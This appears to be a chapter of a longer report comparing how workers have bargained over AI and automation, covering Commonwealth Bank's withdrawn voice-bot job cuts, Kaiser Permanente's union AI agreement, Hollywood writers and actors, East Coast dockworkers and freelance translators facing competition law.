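Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's biggest lender, withdrew 45 job cuts after the Finance Sector Union challenged the bank's claim that an AI system on its phone line had made the jobs unnecessary. CBA had confirmed the cuts little more than three weeks before withdrawing them. The union represents about 22,000 people, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

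### The voice bot and the 45 jobs

The bank's voice bot went live on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. It works out what callers want and passes them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. On 29 July CBA confirmed to Reuters (2025) that it was cutting 45 jobs, and said that "some roles and work can change" as it invested more than A$2 billion in its operations. The Finance Sector Union counted 90 cuts in total. In *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*, it told members that the round included Customer Messaging Specialists, whose work staff at CBA India also do.

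CBA said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the Finance Sector Union complained that CBA would not provide evidence for the figure, explain how it had chosen the roles or hand over its health and safety risk assessment.

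Even if the figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it looks small for 45 jobs. Full-time staff in Australia usually work 38 hours a week. If they spend two-thirds of that time on calls and each call takes ten minutes, one person handles 152 calls a week, and 2,000 calls would occupy about 13 people. The bot could have accounted for the other 32 jobs by shortening the calls it passed on, but at a minute saved per call, it would have had to pass on nearly 50,000 calls a week. A bank of CBA's size may well get that many, but only CBA knew whether it did.

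On 21 August the bank said it would keep the roles. In a statement quoted by Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, it said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. They promised the 45 staff an apology and let them stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

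The bot may still have worked as the bank claimed. If it handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more, staff would be answering 1,000 more than before, and the bank would still need them.

### What Australian law requires

Most of the relevant rules are in the Fair Work Act 2009 and in enterprise agreements, the Australian form of collective agreement. An agreement covers everyone in the jobs it lists, whether or not they belong to the union. CBA's agreement covers staff up to Executive Manager level, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Our 2026 CBA Enterprise Agreement*.

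The Act requires every agreement to include a term on consultation over major workplace change, and a model term applies if an agreement lacks one. Under the model term, the employer must consult once it has made a "definite decision" to introduce a major change, including a change in technology, that is likely to affect employees significantly. It must tell those affected, give them relevant information in writing, discuss ways to avoid or reduce the harm, and genuinely consider what they or their representatives say. It may withhold commercially sensitive information and does not need their consent.

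The model term's definition of a significant effect includes fewer job opportunities as well as dismissals. On paper, it is therefore better suited than Yale's layoff rules to jobs that disappear gradually as vacancies go unfilled.

Consultation also matters to whether a redundancy is lawful. A dismissal is a "genuine redundancy" only if three conditions hold:

- the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, because its operations have changed;
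- it has consulted as the agreement requires;
- it could not reasonably have moved the person to another job in the business.

If any of these conditions is not met, the employee may be able to claim unfair dismissal. Under a separate rule, an employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological or similar reasons must notify the unions that have members among them and give those unions a chance to discuss alternatives. The remedy is weak because the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, cannot order reinstatement for a breach of that rule.

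These duties gave the union grounds to test the bank's claim that calls had fallen by 2,000. The bank justified the redundancies by saying it no longer needed the work, and it cited the fall in calls as evidence. Staff could not discuss alternatives unless they could ask whether calls had really fallen. Once CBA declined to show its figures, the union could take the matter to the Commission through the disputes procedure that every agreement must include.

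The Commission can bring the two sides together and recommend a solution, but it can impose one only if the agreement gives it that power. One of the union's demands in 2026 was the right to take every matter in the agreement to arbitration, so the 2023 agreement probably excluded some. The Commission may therefore not have been able to order CBA to keep the jobs, but CBA still faced a hearing at which it would have to defend a number that its own call-centre staff said was false.

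### Why the bank backed down

CBA reversed its decision four days before the next hearing, due on 25 August, and before any ruling. The Finance Sector Union says the bank's claim about call volumes did not stand up to the evidence in the dispute. The timing fits that account, but the bank may also have had a political motive. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* notes that the news coincided with the federal government's Economic Reform Roundtable, where unions were pressing for rules on AI. The bank may have wanted to avoid becoming an example in that debate.

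The bank's explanation, that it misjudged demand, is probably also true. With calls still rising, cutting 45 people would have been a mistake even if nobody had objected. The dispute probably led the bank to admit this sooner. Without a union to ask for the figures, CBA could have discovered its error after the 45 had left, and then hired replacements in Australia or India.

### Cuts and new tools in 2026

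The reversal saved jobs, but the bank kept using the technology and cutting other jobs. In February 2026 it announced a training scheme worth about A$90 million over three years, described in its *Future workforce* (2026). It said about 5,000 employees had moved to a new role inside the bank in the previous year and more than 30,000 had received AI training. The figures below on job cuts come from Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), except those for the round of 120, which come from Henderson's *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (2026).

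| Round in 2026 | Jobs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 300 | Mostly technology, some in retail, business banking and human resources |
| Later round | About 120 | 43 at Bankwest, a subsidiary; automation directly affected six jobs |
| July | 176 | Technology and engineering |
| September | 172 | Technology staff in New South Wales |

These rounds add up to about 768 job cuts, while the union had counted more than 1,000 for the year by September. The union may be including smaller rounds that got less attention. CBA says more than 500 of the people whose roles it cut have moved to other roles in the bank. If CBA's figure and the union's are both right, perhaps half of those affected still work there.

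CBA now gives reasons for job cuts that are harder to check. In July 2025 it attributed 45 job cuts to an AI system and cited a number of calls, which the union disproved or at least made impossible to defend. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that "customer needs, technology and how we work continue to evolve", which is too vague to disprove at a tribunal. The union accused the bank in July of "fake redundancies", with similar jobs advertised in India, and CBA denied it. An employer that has been embarrassed over AI has good reason to say less about it next time, which makes official counts of AI-related job losses less reliable.

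Meanwhile, the bank has continued to automate how it directs customers. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports on a newer system that connects customers to the right support and that CBA plans to extend to other divisions. The system's function is similar to that of the voice bot in 2025.

None of the four rounds cut the 45 jobs again, so the reversal has lasted in that narrow sense. However, the bank offered to pay the 45 workers to leave, and its announcement gave no figure for those who stayed.

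### The new agreement

The union sought permanent rules in response to the episode. The bank's 2023 agreement nominally expired on 30 June 2026 but stays in force until a new one replaces it. Around mid-2026, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA doesn’t care about your job security*, the bank was refusing any additional protection against AI. By November the bank and the union had agreed in principle on a text. The union's *Commonwealth Bank Enterprise Agreement 2026* (2026) lists the text's main features and what the union originally asked for.

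| The union asked for | The union's summary of the deal includes |
|---|---|
| No forced redundancies because of AI | A "Sustainable Workforce" provision on workforce change, support and retraining |
| Stronger consultation rights on proposed AI systems | An AI committee |
| A voice before any definite decision | Nothing specific |
| No more offshoring | Nothing specific |

The summary ends with "and more", so the full text may contain some of what is missing here. Staff voted between 12 and 17 November. Even after a yes vote, the Commission must approve an agreement before it takes effect.

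The union's demands are a good guide to what went wrong in 2025. It wanted consultation to include everyone in the affected team, "so broader impacts such as increased workloads can be addressed". That would include the staff who answer the calls after a colleague's job is cut. The union also wanted comprehensive training before a new system is introduced and a risk assessment with every change.

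Whether the committee helps will depend on when it meets and what information it gets. If it had been told about the system before the bank bought it, and shown the forecast of calls, it would have caught the mistake about the 45 jobs in May or June, but it would not have done so from a quarterly presentation.

Cbus, a pension fund for the building industry, has accepted more definite terms. It must consult staff on changes that result from AI and allow five extra days if a change affects someone's role, according to the Finance Sector Union's *A gold standard*. The union calls this the first agreement of its kind at an Australian finance employer. Cbus is unusually sympathetic to unions, which nominate some of its directors, and a listed bank would probably resist similar terms.

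### Should employers have to ask first?

Australian unions want the law to require what Cbus did voluntarily, and more. Before the 2025 roundtable, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national federation, proposed that employers should have to reach an agreement with staff on how they will use AI before introducing it. This would require staff consent, which goes well beyond the present duty to consult. The Finance Sector Union is campaigning for regulation and "genuine worker consultation". In November 2026 it gave ministers a report based on long interviews with finance workers, who described rushed systems, little training and extra work correcting AI's mistakes. CPA's *Finance workers* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, quotes the union as saying that finance workers "are not anti-AI". The union's interviews can't show how common the problems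 are, though only a third of respondents to the Australian Services Union's survey reported any consultation about AI.

Employers' groups such as the Business Council of Australia prefer to rely on existing law and add rules only where someone can show a gap. They have a fair point that the consultation rules already mention technology. A duty to seek agreement on every system would be hard to apply when suppliers update their software every few weeks, and it could give a union a veto over tools that most of its members want. Some companies accept voluntary arrangements instead. In January 2026 Microsoft Australia and the ACTU signed a framework to give workers a voice in AI projects, but it isn't legally binding, according to The Age's *Unions Achieve Significant Win in AI Rollout with Microsoft Agreement* (2026).

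Both sides can cite the CBA case, because existing law was enough to undo a bad decision, but only after 45 people had spent more than three weeks expecting to lose their jobs. The weak point is that the duty to consult begins only after a "definite decision", when the employer has usually paid for the system and announced the savings. Starting the duty at the proposal stage, and limiting it to systems likely to affect jobs, would meet the objection about software updates and still leave the final decision to the employer. The extra delay at Cbus is five days, compared with the three weeks or so that CBA spent reviewing a decision it could have checked beforehand.

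The federal government has so far sided more with employers on legislation. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped earlier proposals for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and relied mainly on existing laws. In November 2026 the Finance Sector Union was still waiting for the government's plan to protect workers. Parliament has been more combative. Ed Husic, a Labor MP and former industry minister, chairs the committee that questions the banks. On the eve of its hearings with the four largest banks' chief executives, he called big business's use of AI and its effect on jobs "really serious" (The Queenslander, *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026). The committee can embarrass the chief executives but has no power to make the banks consult anyone.

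### Customer-service staff and technology staff

The four tests are easier to apply here than at Yale because the bank cut two very different groups of workers under the same agreement.

| Test | The 45 customer-service staff, 2025 | Technology staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Job losses came up for discussion after the bot was running | Job losses were open to discussion, but the bank did not say how far AI caused them |
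| Presence | The union acted for them | The same union acted for them |
| Say | A right to consultation after the decision | The same right |
| Effect | The bank withdrew the cuts | The bank went ahead |

Both groups fail the say test, since neither had a right to be heard before the bank decided. The customer-service staff did better on effect than colleagues who earn more, would probably find work more easily and belong to a mostly male field. That counts against the idea that CBA gave call-centre workers less weight than others. But their result was partly luck, because the bank had given a reason that they could check from their own desks.

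Call-centre staff also had some representation in the later talks. The Finance Sector Union's *We’ve presented CBA with our priorities for new Agreement* lists the union's seven bargaining representatives. One was a technology engineer, and another was a customer service representative from Direct Banking, the division that lost the 45 jobs.

Neither the bank's nor the union's statements broke down the 45 by sex. The union puts CBA's gender pay gap at 27.6%, which suggests that women hold more of its lower-paid jobs but doesn't show how many of the 45 were women. The case therefore shows how the bank treated an exposed occupation, not how it treated women.

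Messaging specialists and staff in India gained less from the dispute. The reversal covered only 45 of the 90 roles in the July 2025 round and excluded the messaging specialists, whose work CBA could send to India. The agreement did not cover the staff in India. The union was asking the bank to stop offshoring and to prefer candidates in Australia, so on that question the interests of staff in India conflicted with those of the only workers represented in the negotiations.

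## Health workers at Kaiser Permanente

Staff at Commonwealth Bank had no right to be heard until the bank had made its decision. In August 2025 the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a group of American unions, negotiated terms with Kaiser Permanente that apply earlier, at least on paper, while the employer is still deciding what an AI system should do. Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit organisation that insures 12.9 million people and treats them in its own hospitals and clinics. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of its more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians, other professionals and service staff. Nursing is a mostly female occupation, so women probably hold most of these jobs.

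### A study from inside the talks

According to *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026), seventeen union and seventeen management representatives negotiated the deal in six meetings between May and August 2025, totaling more than 150 hours. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before either side proposes terms. The Alliance's members include UNAC/UHCP, which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, the United Food and Commercial Workers, and nurses' unions in Oregon and Hawaii.

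Thomas Kochan had helped shape the talks. In late 2024 he briefed the Alliance's leaders and then a joint committee with management, and he suggested the AI subgroup and a way of involving workers at every stage of a technology. Both sides could comment on a draft of the study before publication. Its funders were the Worker Empowerment Research Fund, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and two MIT bodies, including the institute where Kochan and Kelly work. The researchers sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's. Their account is therefore good evidence of what people said in the meetings they attended, but weaker evidence that the agreement is a "landmark", as they call it.

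The hardest argument was over what "early involvement" meant. The unions wanted to help define the problem that a tool would solve. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because many units buy technology separately and some of the information is confidential. They sometimes said that the earliest realistic point was when the rollout was being planned. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would produce a stream of grievances. The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. The final text does not include the word "inception" or a duty to provide a list.

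### What the three commitments require

The text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), opens with three commitments.

- **Relational care.** AI must complement clinical judgement and professional practice, with people able to evaluate and intervene "as appropriate". The unions had pressed for protection when staff override a system's recommendation. Managers answered that the law already holds licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. That doesn't help staff without a licence, and the negotiators added the words "professional practice" to cover them.
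- **Employee voice.** Kaiser will incorporate employees' input into the life of a technology, which "may include" anything from identifying the problem to evaluating the result. Kaiser has to take input, but the text does not guarantee it at any particular stage.
- **Ethical use.** Both sides promise to avoid bias and to be transparent and accountable. The one specific duty is that Kaiser must inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI system that will monitor productivity or performance.

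Kochan and colleagues conclude that these commitments do not establish clear, enforceable guardrails.

### How a new tool would go through the procedure

Suppose Kaiser plans an automated phone line for booking appointments in two of its regions. Kaiser promises "timely communication", but the agreement sets no notice period for the clerks who now take those calls, whereas Yale must at least try to give 90 days' notice. Kaiser will also share its plans with a national task force, which covers projects that affect two or more regions. The task force would consider a phone line in one region only if one side raised it and the members agreed to look at it.

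The task force has five members from the unions and five from management. Each union seat represents about 12,400 workers, and because the seats are intended for senior people, the booking clerks have none of their own. The members can question the plan, bring in experts and recommend changes or training, but they cannot veto or delay the phone line. Only the local unions could delay it, and they keep whatever rights they already have to notice and to bargaining over a change's effects.

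Ideas can also start with staff. Kaiser has more than 3,500 "unit-based teams", in which frontline workers and managers from the same department, often with a doctor, meet to improve how they work. Under the agreement, these teams will get training in innovation and a better database for their projects. The negotiators couldn't agree on who should sort the ideas before they reach the national level. If every team sent in one idea a year and the task force spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 583 hours, or nearly 15 full working weeks.

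For clerks who lose their work to the phone line, the important document is the Labor Management Partnership's much older *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999), which commits Kaiser to redeploying displaced staff rather than laying them off. Kaiser should look for a job with similar hours, duties, shift, location and pay. A clerk who has to take a lower-paid job keeps her old rate for a transition period of at least a year. After that, if she earned $35 an hour and the new job pays $28, her full-time income would fall by about $14,600 a year, unless her region has agreed on something better. SEIU-UHW, a Kaiser union outside the Alliance that has the same pact, adds that at least 60 days of talks on alternatives come first.

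The pact has two gaps that matter for AI. First, Kaiser's leaders can declare "extraordinary circumstances", and the examples include technological changes that affect job classifications. The two sides would then decide what is appropriate in a high-level review, and the usual minimum terms would not apply. Second, the pact lists attrition among the ways to avoid layoffs, so Kaiser could let the number of booking clerks shrink as people leave, much as Local 34 says Yale does. Kaiser staff are better placed than Yale's when jobs are redesigned, because their agreement refers to existing rules on union representation of new positions, which could keep those jobs in the union. At Yale, some writing work passed to managers.

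How a union can enforce the AI terms depends on which document contains them. Kochan and colleagues report that the parties attached the terms to each local contract, but OFNHP (2026), the nurses' union in Oregon, places them in a separate Partnership Addendum. A local union can file a grievance over a breach of its own contract. Under Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), the March settlement text for Oregon and Hawaii, national disputes filed after the old national agreement expired cannot go to arbitration. If OFNHP is right, a union could hardly force Kaiser to convene the task force. Disputes over notice of monitoring tools go through the local contracts in either case.

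### What Kaiser has done so far

The AI terms were ready in August 2025, before the contracts were settled. Alliance unions struck for five days in October, and UNAC/UHCP struck for four weeks in early 2026. Kaiser ended national bargaining and dealt with each union separately. On 16 April it announced in *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) that members had ratified 52 agreements. The latest news on how Kaiser is carrying out the AI terms is from late September, in MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*.

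| Promise | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the task force | 120 days after ratification, so mid-August 2026 at the latest | Still a future step in the MIT study of July |
| Choose who will support staff ideas in each region | 1 April 2026, three days before the Oregon union's last date to ratify | Not reported |
| Show staff ideas in the project database | None | Kaiser was upgrading it in September |
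| Decide the future of the partnership | 31 December 2026 | Talks were due to start by mid-July |

There is no known case of Kaiser changing, delaying or dropping a tool because of the agreement. The contracts are less than a year old, so this is weak evidence that the agreement will fail. But the first term of the Partnership Addendum ends on 31 December. If the two sides don't agree on a new term, the addendum will last as long as the wider partnership, which they are renegotiating.

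### Nurses who stayed outside

Kaiser has dropped at least two AI projects after workers objected, but the union involved in both was the California Nurses Association (CNA), which is not in the Alliance. CNA bargains for 25,000 Kaiser nurses, about 1,000 of them in call centres. According to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), Kaiser began testing a tool in summer 2024 that rated the empathy and tone of nurses on advice calls. Nurses signed a petition, and the tests ended that November, nine months before the Alliance agreed its AI terms. Managers told the union they might bring the tool back. CNA also says it stopped a pilot that would have used cameras in place of the staff who sit with confused patients.

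CNA's aims are close to what the Alliance negotiated. In 2024 the union asked for nurses to take part in "every step" of decisions on AI (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurses protest AI at Kaiser Permanente*). CNA differs more from the Alliance in its methods, relying on protests, strikes and proposals for state laws. Its members held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026, and in September they picketed over staffing and AI during contract talks (Vinasco, 2026, *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*). Cathy Kennedy, the union's president, thinks Kaiser's AI is part of a long effort to limit nurses' autonomy, and wants companies to show that a system is effective and fair before anyone uses it on patients.

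Kaiser's critics have distrusted the partnership from early on. When Kaiser and its partner unions signed the job-security pact in 1999, one critic said that "far more is being given up than gained", according to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*. The critic conceded that the year of protection was unusually strong and went beyond CNA's own agreement. Money may add to the suspicion today, because under the March terms Kaiser pays $11 million a year into the Alliance's partnership trust, about $180 for each worker, and can stop paying a union's share if that union leaves the Alliance.

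CNA's contract requires Kaiser to notify the union of new technology, but the union says this sometimes doesn't happen, so it asks members to report any tools they come across. The Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a second group inside the partnership, has an AI committee and runs a similar campaign because, it says, managers too often introduce AI quietly. Kaiser told The Markup that it uses AI with human oversight and puts patients' safety first, but it declined to provide a list of its systems.

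### Why the Alliance got these terms

The partnership explains the form of the agreement well. Kaiser and its unions formed it in 1997 to end years of conflict, and the negotiators modelled the AI task force on an earlier joint body that looked for savings. Because the 1999 pact already covered job losses, they could discuss AI without first fighting over layoffs. But the Coalition's unions share that history and still report finding out late, so a partnership alone does not make managers consult unions.

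Professional licences give nurses authority over a system's advice, and managers accepted this readily. But CNA's nurses have the same licences without the same agreement, and many of the Alliance's members have no licence. Staff shortages are a weaker explanation. They came up early in the talks, but negotiators seldom returned to them. They also didn't lead Kaiser to raise its pay offer. In March 2026 the unions accepted the same 21.5% rise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October, before most of the strike days.

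Kochan and colleagues give more weight to the unions acting together, and argue that none could have won these terms alone. But CNA's record suggests that one large union can stop a tool without allies. The Alliance's unity did give a service worker with little bargaining power the same contract language as a nurse. Elsewhere at Kaiser, terms have differed between groups. KQED reported that Kaiser accepted contract language on AI for therapists in Southern California, then soon afterwards refused the same language for those in Northern California because it wanted flexibility.

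Kaiser may also have given up little by agreeing to the terms. It settled them seven months before it settled pay, and it kept the final decision on every system.

### Kaiser under the four tests

The agreement passes the scope test, although the task force deals with rollouts, training, hiring and discipline while a separate pact deals with job losses. It does well on presence, since the unions hold half the seats on the task force and another 20 union members observed the talks. The Coalition's members will use many of the same systems, but the negotiators left open whether the Coalition would have a seat. On say, the unions have a right to be consulted on large projects and informed about monitoring, but no right to refuse. The consultation could come earlier than it did at Commonwealth Bank, but it is harder to enforce than the talks on effects that Yale must hold with its clerks. The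 agreement has not yet passed the effect test.

A mostly female workforce has therefore won a broader say than the other office and bank workers so far, though not a stronger one. Much of that workforce is less exposed to generative AI than clerks are, so the case is better evidence about women at work than about women in the most exposed jobs. A Kaiser doctor told the negotiators that staff could adopt a surgical robot successfully only after clinicians had evaluated it directly as experts. Booking clerks are just as expert in phone calls that go wrong, but the agreement gives them no such part in choosing a phone system.

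## Film writers, dockworkers and freelance translators

The case of Kaiser's booking clerks suggests that high exposure alone doesn't give a group a say. Bargaining power, meaning how much it would cost an employer to go ahead without the workers' cooperation, may matter more. American film and television writers, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, and freelance translators are worth comparing because they differ widely in both exposure and bargaining power.

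### Writers and actors in Hollywood

The Writers Guild of America bargains with the major studios and streaming services as a group. When its members went on strike in May 2023, the studios would not negotiate over AI, according to the Authors Guild. The strike lasted nearly five months, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that members approved the contract that ended it with 99% of the vote.

The guild's eastern branch (WGAE) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* the contract's AI terms, which mainly concern pay and credit. A company can't count text from an AI system as a writer's work. If it gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to improve, it must treat her as the first writer and can't pay her only the rewrite fee. It must tell her that the material came from AI, and it can't make her use AI. The studios also agreed to meet the guild to discuss their plans for AI.

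These terms remove much of the saving from replacing a first draft, but they don't oblige a studio to commission a script. Staffing rules protect jobs more directly. One such rule requires a series to employ two writers besides the head writer during production, and the guild's 2026 contract extends it to more streaming and pay-TV programmes.

The 2023 contract expired on 1 May 2026. Its replacement runs for four years instead of the usual three, and members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026). It keeps the earlier AI terms and adds one duty for companies that license writers' work to train commercial AI systems. They must notify the guild in writing and, on request, discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The guild did not gain the right to refuse a licence or a guaranteed share of the money. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting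 in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI.

AI improved enormously between the two contracts, so writers' exposure must have risen, but their AI terms hardly changed. One reason may be that the guild had less bargaining power, since studios were making fewer programmes and employing fewer writers. Another may be that the guild put its health fund first. The fund was in trouble, and the WGA estimates that the deal will bring it at least $321 million more over four years. Writers who had already won their main AI demands may reasonably have preferred medical cover.

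The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Its members worried instead that studios would make digital replicas of their faces and voices. The terms that ended the strike require an employer to get an actor's consent to use a replica and, in most cases, to pay again (SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024)). But SAG-AFTRA told members who asked that a producer could refuse to hire anyone who withheld consent. A background actor who needs the day's pay probably can't afford to refuse, though a star can.

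The actors won more on AI in 2026 than the writers did, without a strike. The terms below come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Subject | Actors' terms from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Replica made without a scan | The same protection as one made from a scan |
| Replica that the producer did not create | At least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals (repeat fees) where a live performance would earn them |
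| Dubbing into another language with a replica | Consent required for films and series that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Strikes | No use of a replica where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Wholly artificial performers | Notice, bargaining and possible arbitration |

The strike clause protects the union's bargaining power as well as its members' pay. If a studio could finish a film with replicas of the strikers, a strike would cost it much less.

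SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for a payment into a union fund whenever a producer uses an artificial performer, but the studios rejected the idea. Studio sources in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* say that such performers were still hypothetical for the studios, which dislike writing rules for technology they have not used. The studios agreed instead not to put an artificial performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define. In a dispute, an arbitrator may award more than a human actor would have earned.

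Members approved the deal with more than 90% of the vote, but turnout was about 19%, according to *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). Roughly 17% of eligible members therefore voted for it, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest think of the AI terms.

### Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In October 2024 they stopped container shipping along the East and Gulf coasts for three days, in their first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned to work with a deal on wages but not on automation (Fortune (2024)). Talks broke down in November, resumed less than two weeks before a new strike deadline of 15 January, and quickly led to a settlement. Members approved the contract in February 2025 with nearly 99% in favour.

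The *Master Contract* between the union and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), raises the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 30 September 2030, defining "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships.

For other new technology, the employer must complete a procedure before it buys anything:

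1. The employer writes to the union, describes the technology and its proposed staffing, and certifies that it has not yet bought it.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree on how to introduce it.
3. If they can't agree, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the matter.
4. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the ruling is binding.

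The process could take about seven months with a one-day hearing, and employers may test the technology for around 30 days in the meantime. The union does not have a veto, since an arbitrator can approve a system it opposes. But no other group of workers so far has had a right to binding arbitration before the purchase. Yale's clerks can go to arbitration only over the effects of a change, which Yale may introduce anyway.

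A terminal that an auditor finds in breach pays $10,000 a day. Over a year that is $3.65 million, or the basic annual pay of about 32 dockworkers at the top rate of $54 an hour that took effect on 1 October 2026. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union may withhold its labour.

Automation will continue. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a New Jersey terminal where cranes work partly without human input and one person can run several by video. The contract allows more of these cranes. It requires at least one operator per new crane when the crane is serving ships and trucks at the same time, but leaves staffing at other times to local negotiations and allows staffing on existing cranes to stay the same. As Fortune (2025) points out, ports that protect every current job may still need fewer workers later.

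The union also shares in the gains through a royalty that employers have paid since 1960 on containers its members do not pack or unpack. The royalty compensates for the work lost to containers. Two royalties of $1 a ton each now supplement dockworkers' wages. The actors' proposed payment for artificial performers follows the same logic, but the dockworkers won their royalty when containers were already in use, whereas the studios could say that nobody was using the technology yet.

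The union's power to strike may not fully explain the agreement. Donald Trump, then president-elect, came out against port automation after meeting the union's president, Harold Daggett, who later gave Trump "full credit" for the deal. Employers therefore faced opposition from the incoming president as well as the threat of another strike. Port operators argue that American ports are falling behind Rotterdam and Singapore, and the terms may raise costs for importers and their customers by making ports slower or more expensive.

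Even in a strong union, some members may not be heard. Labor Notes reported that members knew little about how their leaders had reached the deal, and that Daggett and his son, the union's vice-president, had gone to see Trump without the rest of the negotiating team.

### Port clerks

The dockworkers' contract also covers clerks and checkers, who keep time sheets and track containers' locations in the yard. Generative AI could do this office work much more easily than it could secure a container. The contract reserves the work for union members and specifies that timekeeping remains theirs even when a computer does it. New software that would change their jobs or staffing must go through the same procedure as a new crane.

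A port clerk and an inventory clerk in an inland warehouse do similar work and would have similar exposure scores. The port clerk has a binding procedure because she shares a contract with people who can stop ships. Comparing the two clerks gives better evidence for the importance of bargaining power than comparing a dockworker with a translator, whose jobs differ much more.

### What freelance translators earn

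Translators are among the workers most exposed to generative AI, and in many countries most of them are women. Publishers Weekly reports that a 2025 Microsoft study ranked translators and interpreters first among occupations for AI's impact, with 98% of their work overlapping with tasks that people gave Microsoft's Copilot. In January 2026 the French division of Harlequin, the romance publisher, stopped using many of its translators and turned to AI tools and freelance post-editors, who correct machine drafts, usually for less than the price of a translation.

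*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) collects several income surveys. Of the 654 freelancers in 42 countries who responded to the 2025 European Language Industry Survey, 57% said they earned enough from freelancing and 23% were considering leaving the profession. Among translators with less than two years' experience, the share who saw the profession as a viable long-term career fell from 69% to 41% in a year.

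Other surveys are less bleak. In a 2024 survey of about 600 people, mostly freelancers, around 70% reported stable or higher rates. A stable rate is a pay cut after inflation, but only 35.5% reported less work. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline, partly* describes a survey of 114 members of a Belgian translators' federation, in which just over a third lost turnover in 2024 and just under a third gained. AI may be helping some translators and hurting others more than it is lowering everyone's income.

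The newest figures here come from *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026), a survey of members of the province's professional association in November and December 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving because of AI and 17.8% were undecided. The association has about 2,750 members, and worried translators were probably more likely to reply. But AI has improved since then, so the pressure on income is unlikely to have eased.

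To protect their careers, the Quebec translators mostly relied on their own efforts, such as specialising or taking courses. Fewer mentioned working with other translators. Acting alone makes sense for each of them, but it lets the client set the terms of post-editing. If a client pays half the usual rate per word for post-editing, a translator must post-edit twice as many words to earn the same, and the client keeps the whole saving.

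### When joint bargaining counts as a cartel

A translator who turns down a job rarely stops the translation from going ahead, because the agency can ask someone else. Translators could have more influence by acting together, but competition law generally treats self-employed people as businesses. If a hundred of them agree on a minimum price per word, they may be forming a cartel. In 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that an international association of conference interpreters had illegally fixed its members' rates. Girletti and Lefer note that legal concerns sometimes discourage translators' associations even from gathering data on rates.

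Screenwriters also move from project to project, but American law treats those who work for studios as employees, so they can bargain and strike together without breaking competition law. In exchange, the studio usually owns the script. Playwrights' work is just as exposed to chatbots. They usually keep their copyright and count as self-employed, and their guild can't bargain for them as a union does.

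The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that the ban on cartels does not apply to collective agreements between employers and workers on pay and conditions. In 2014, in a case about stand-in musicians in Dutch orchestras, it held that the exemption does not cover genuinely self-employed people. The European Commission eased this position in September 2022 with guidelines for self-employed people who rely mainly on their own labour.

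| Translators' situation | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| They earn at least half of their work income from one client | A collective agreement with that client falls outside the cartel ban |
| They work side by side with the client's employees on similar tasks, or through a digital labour platform | The same |
| The client has ten or more staff, or a turnover above €2 million | The Commission will not take action against an agreement |
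| They set a minimum price among themselves, without negotiating with a client | No protection |

Suppose a translator earns €30,000 a year, €12,000 of it from her largest agency. That is 40% of her income, so she doesn't count as dependent on the agency. But if the agency has ten staff, she and her colleagues can negotiate with it collectively without the Commission acting against them. Some legal risk remains, because national courts don't have to follow the guidelines.

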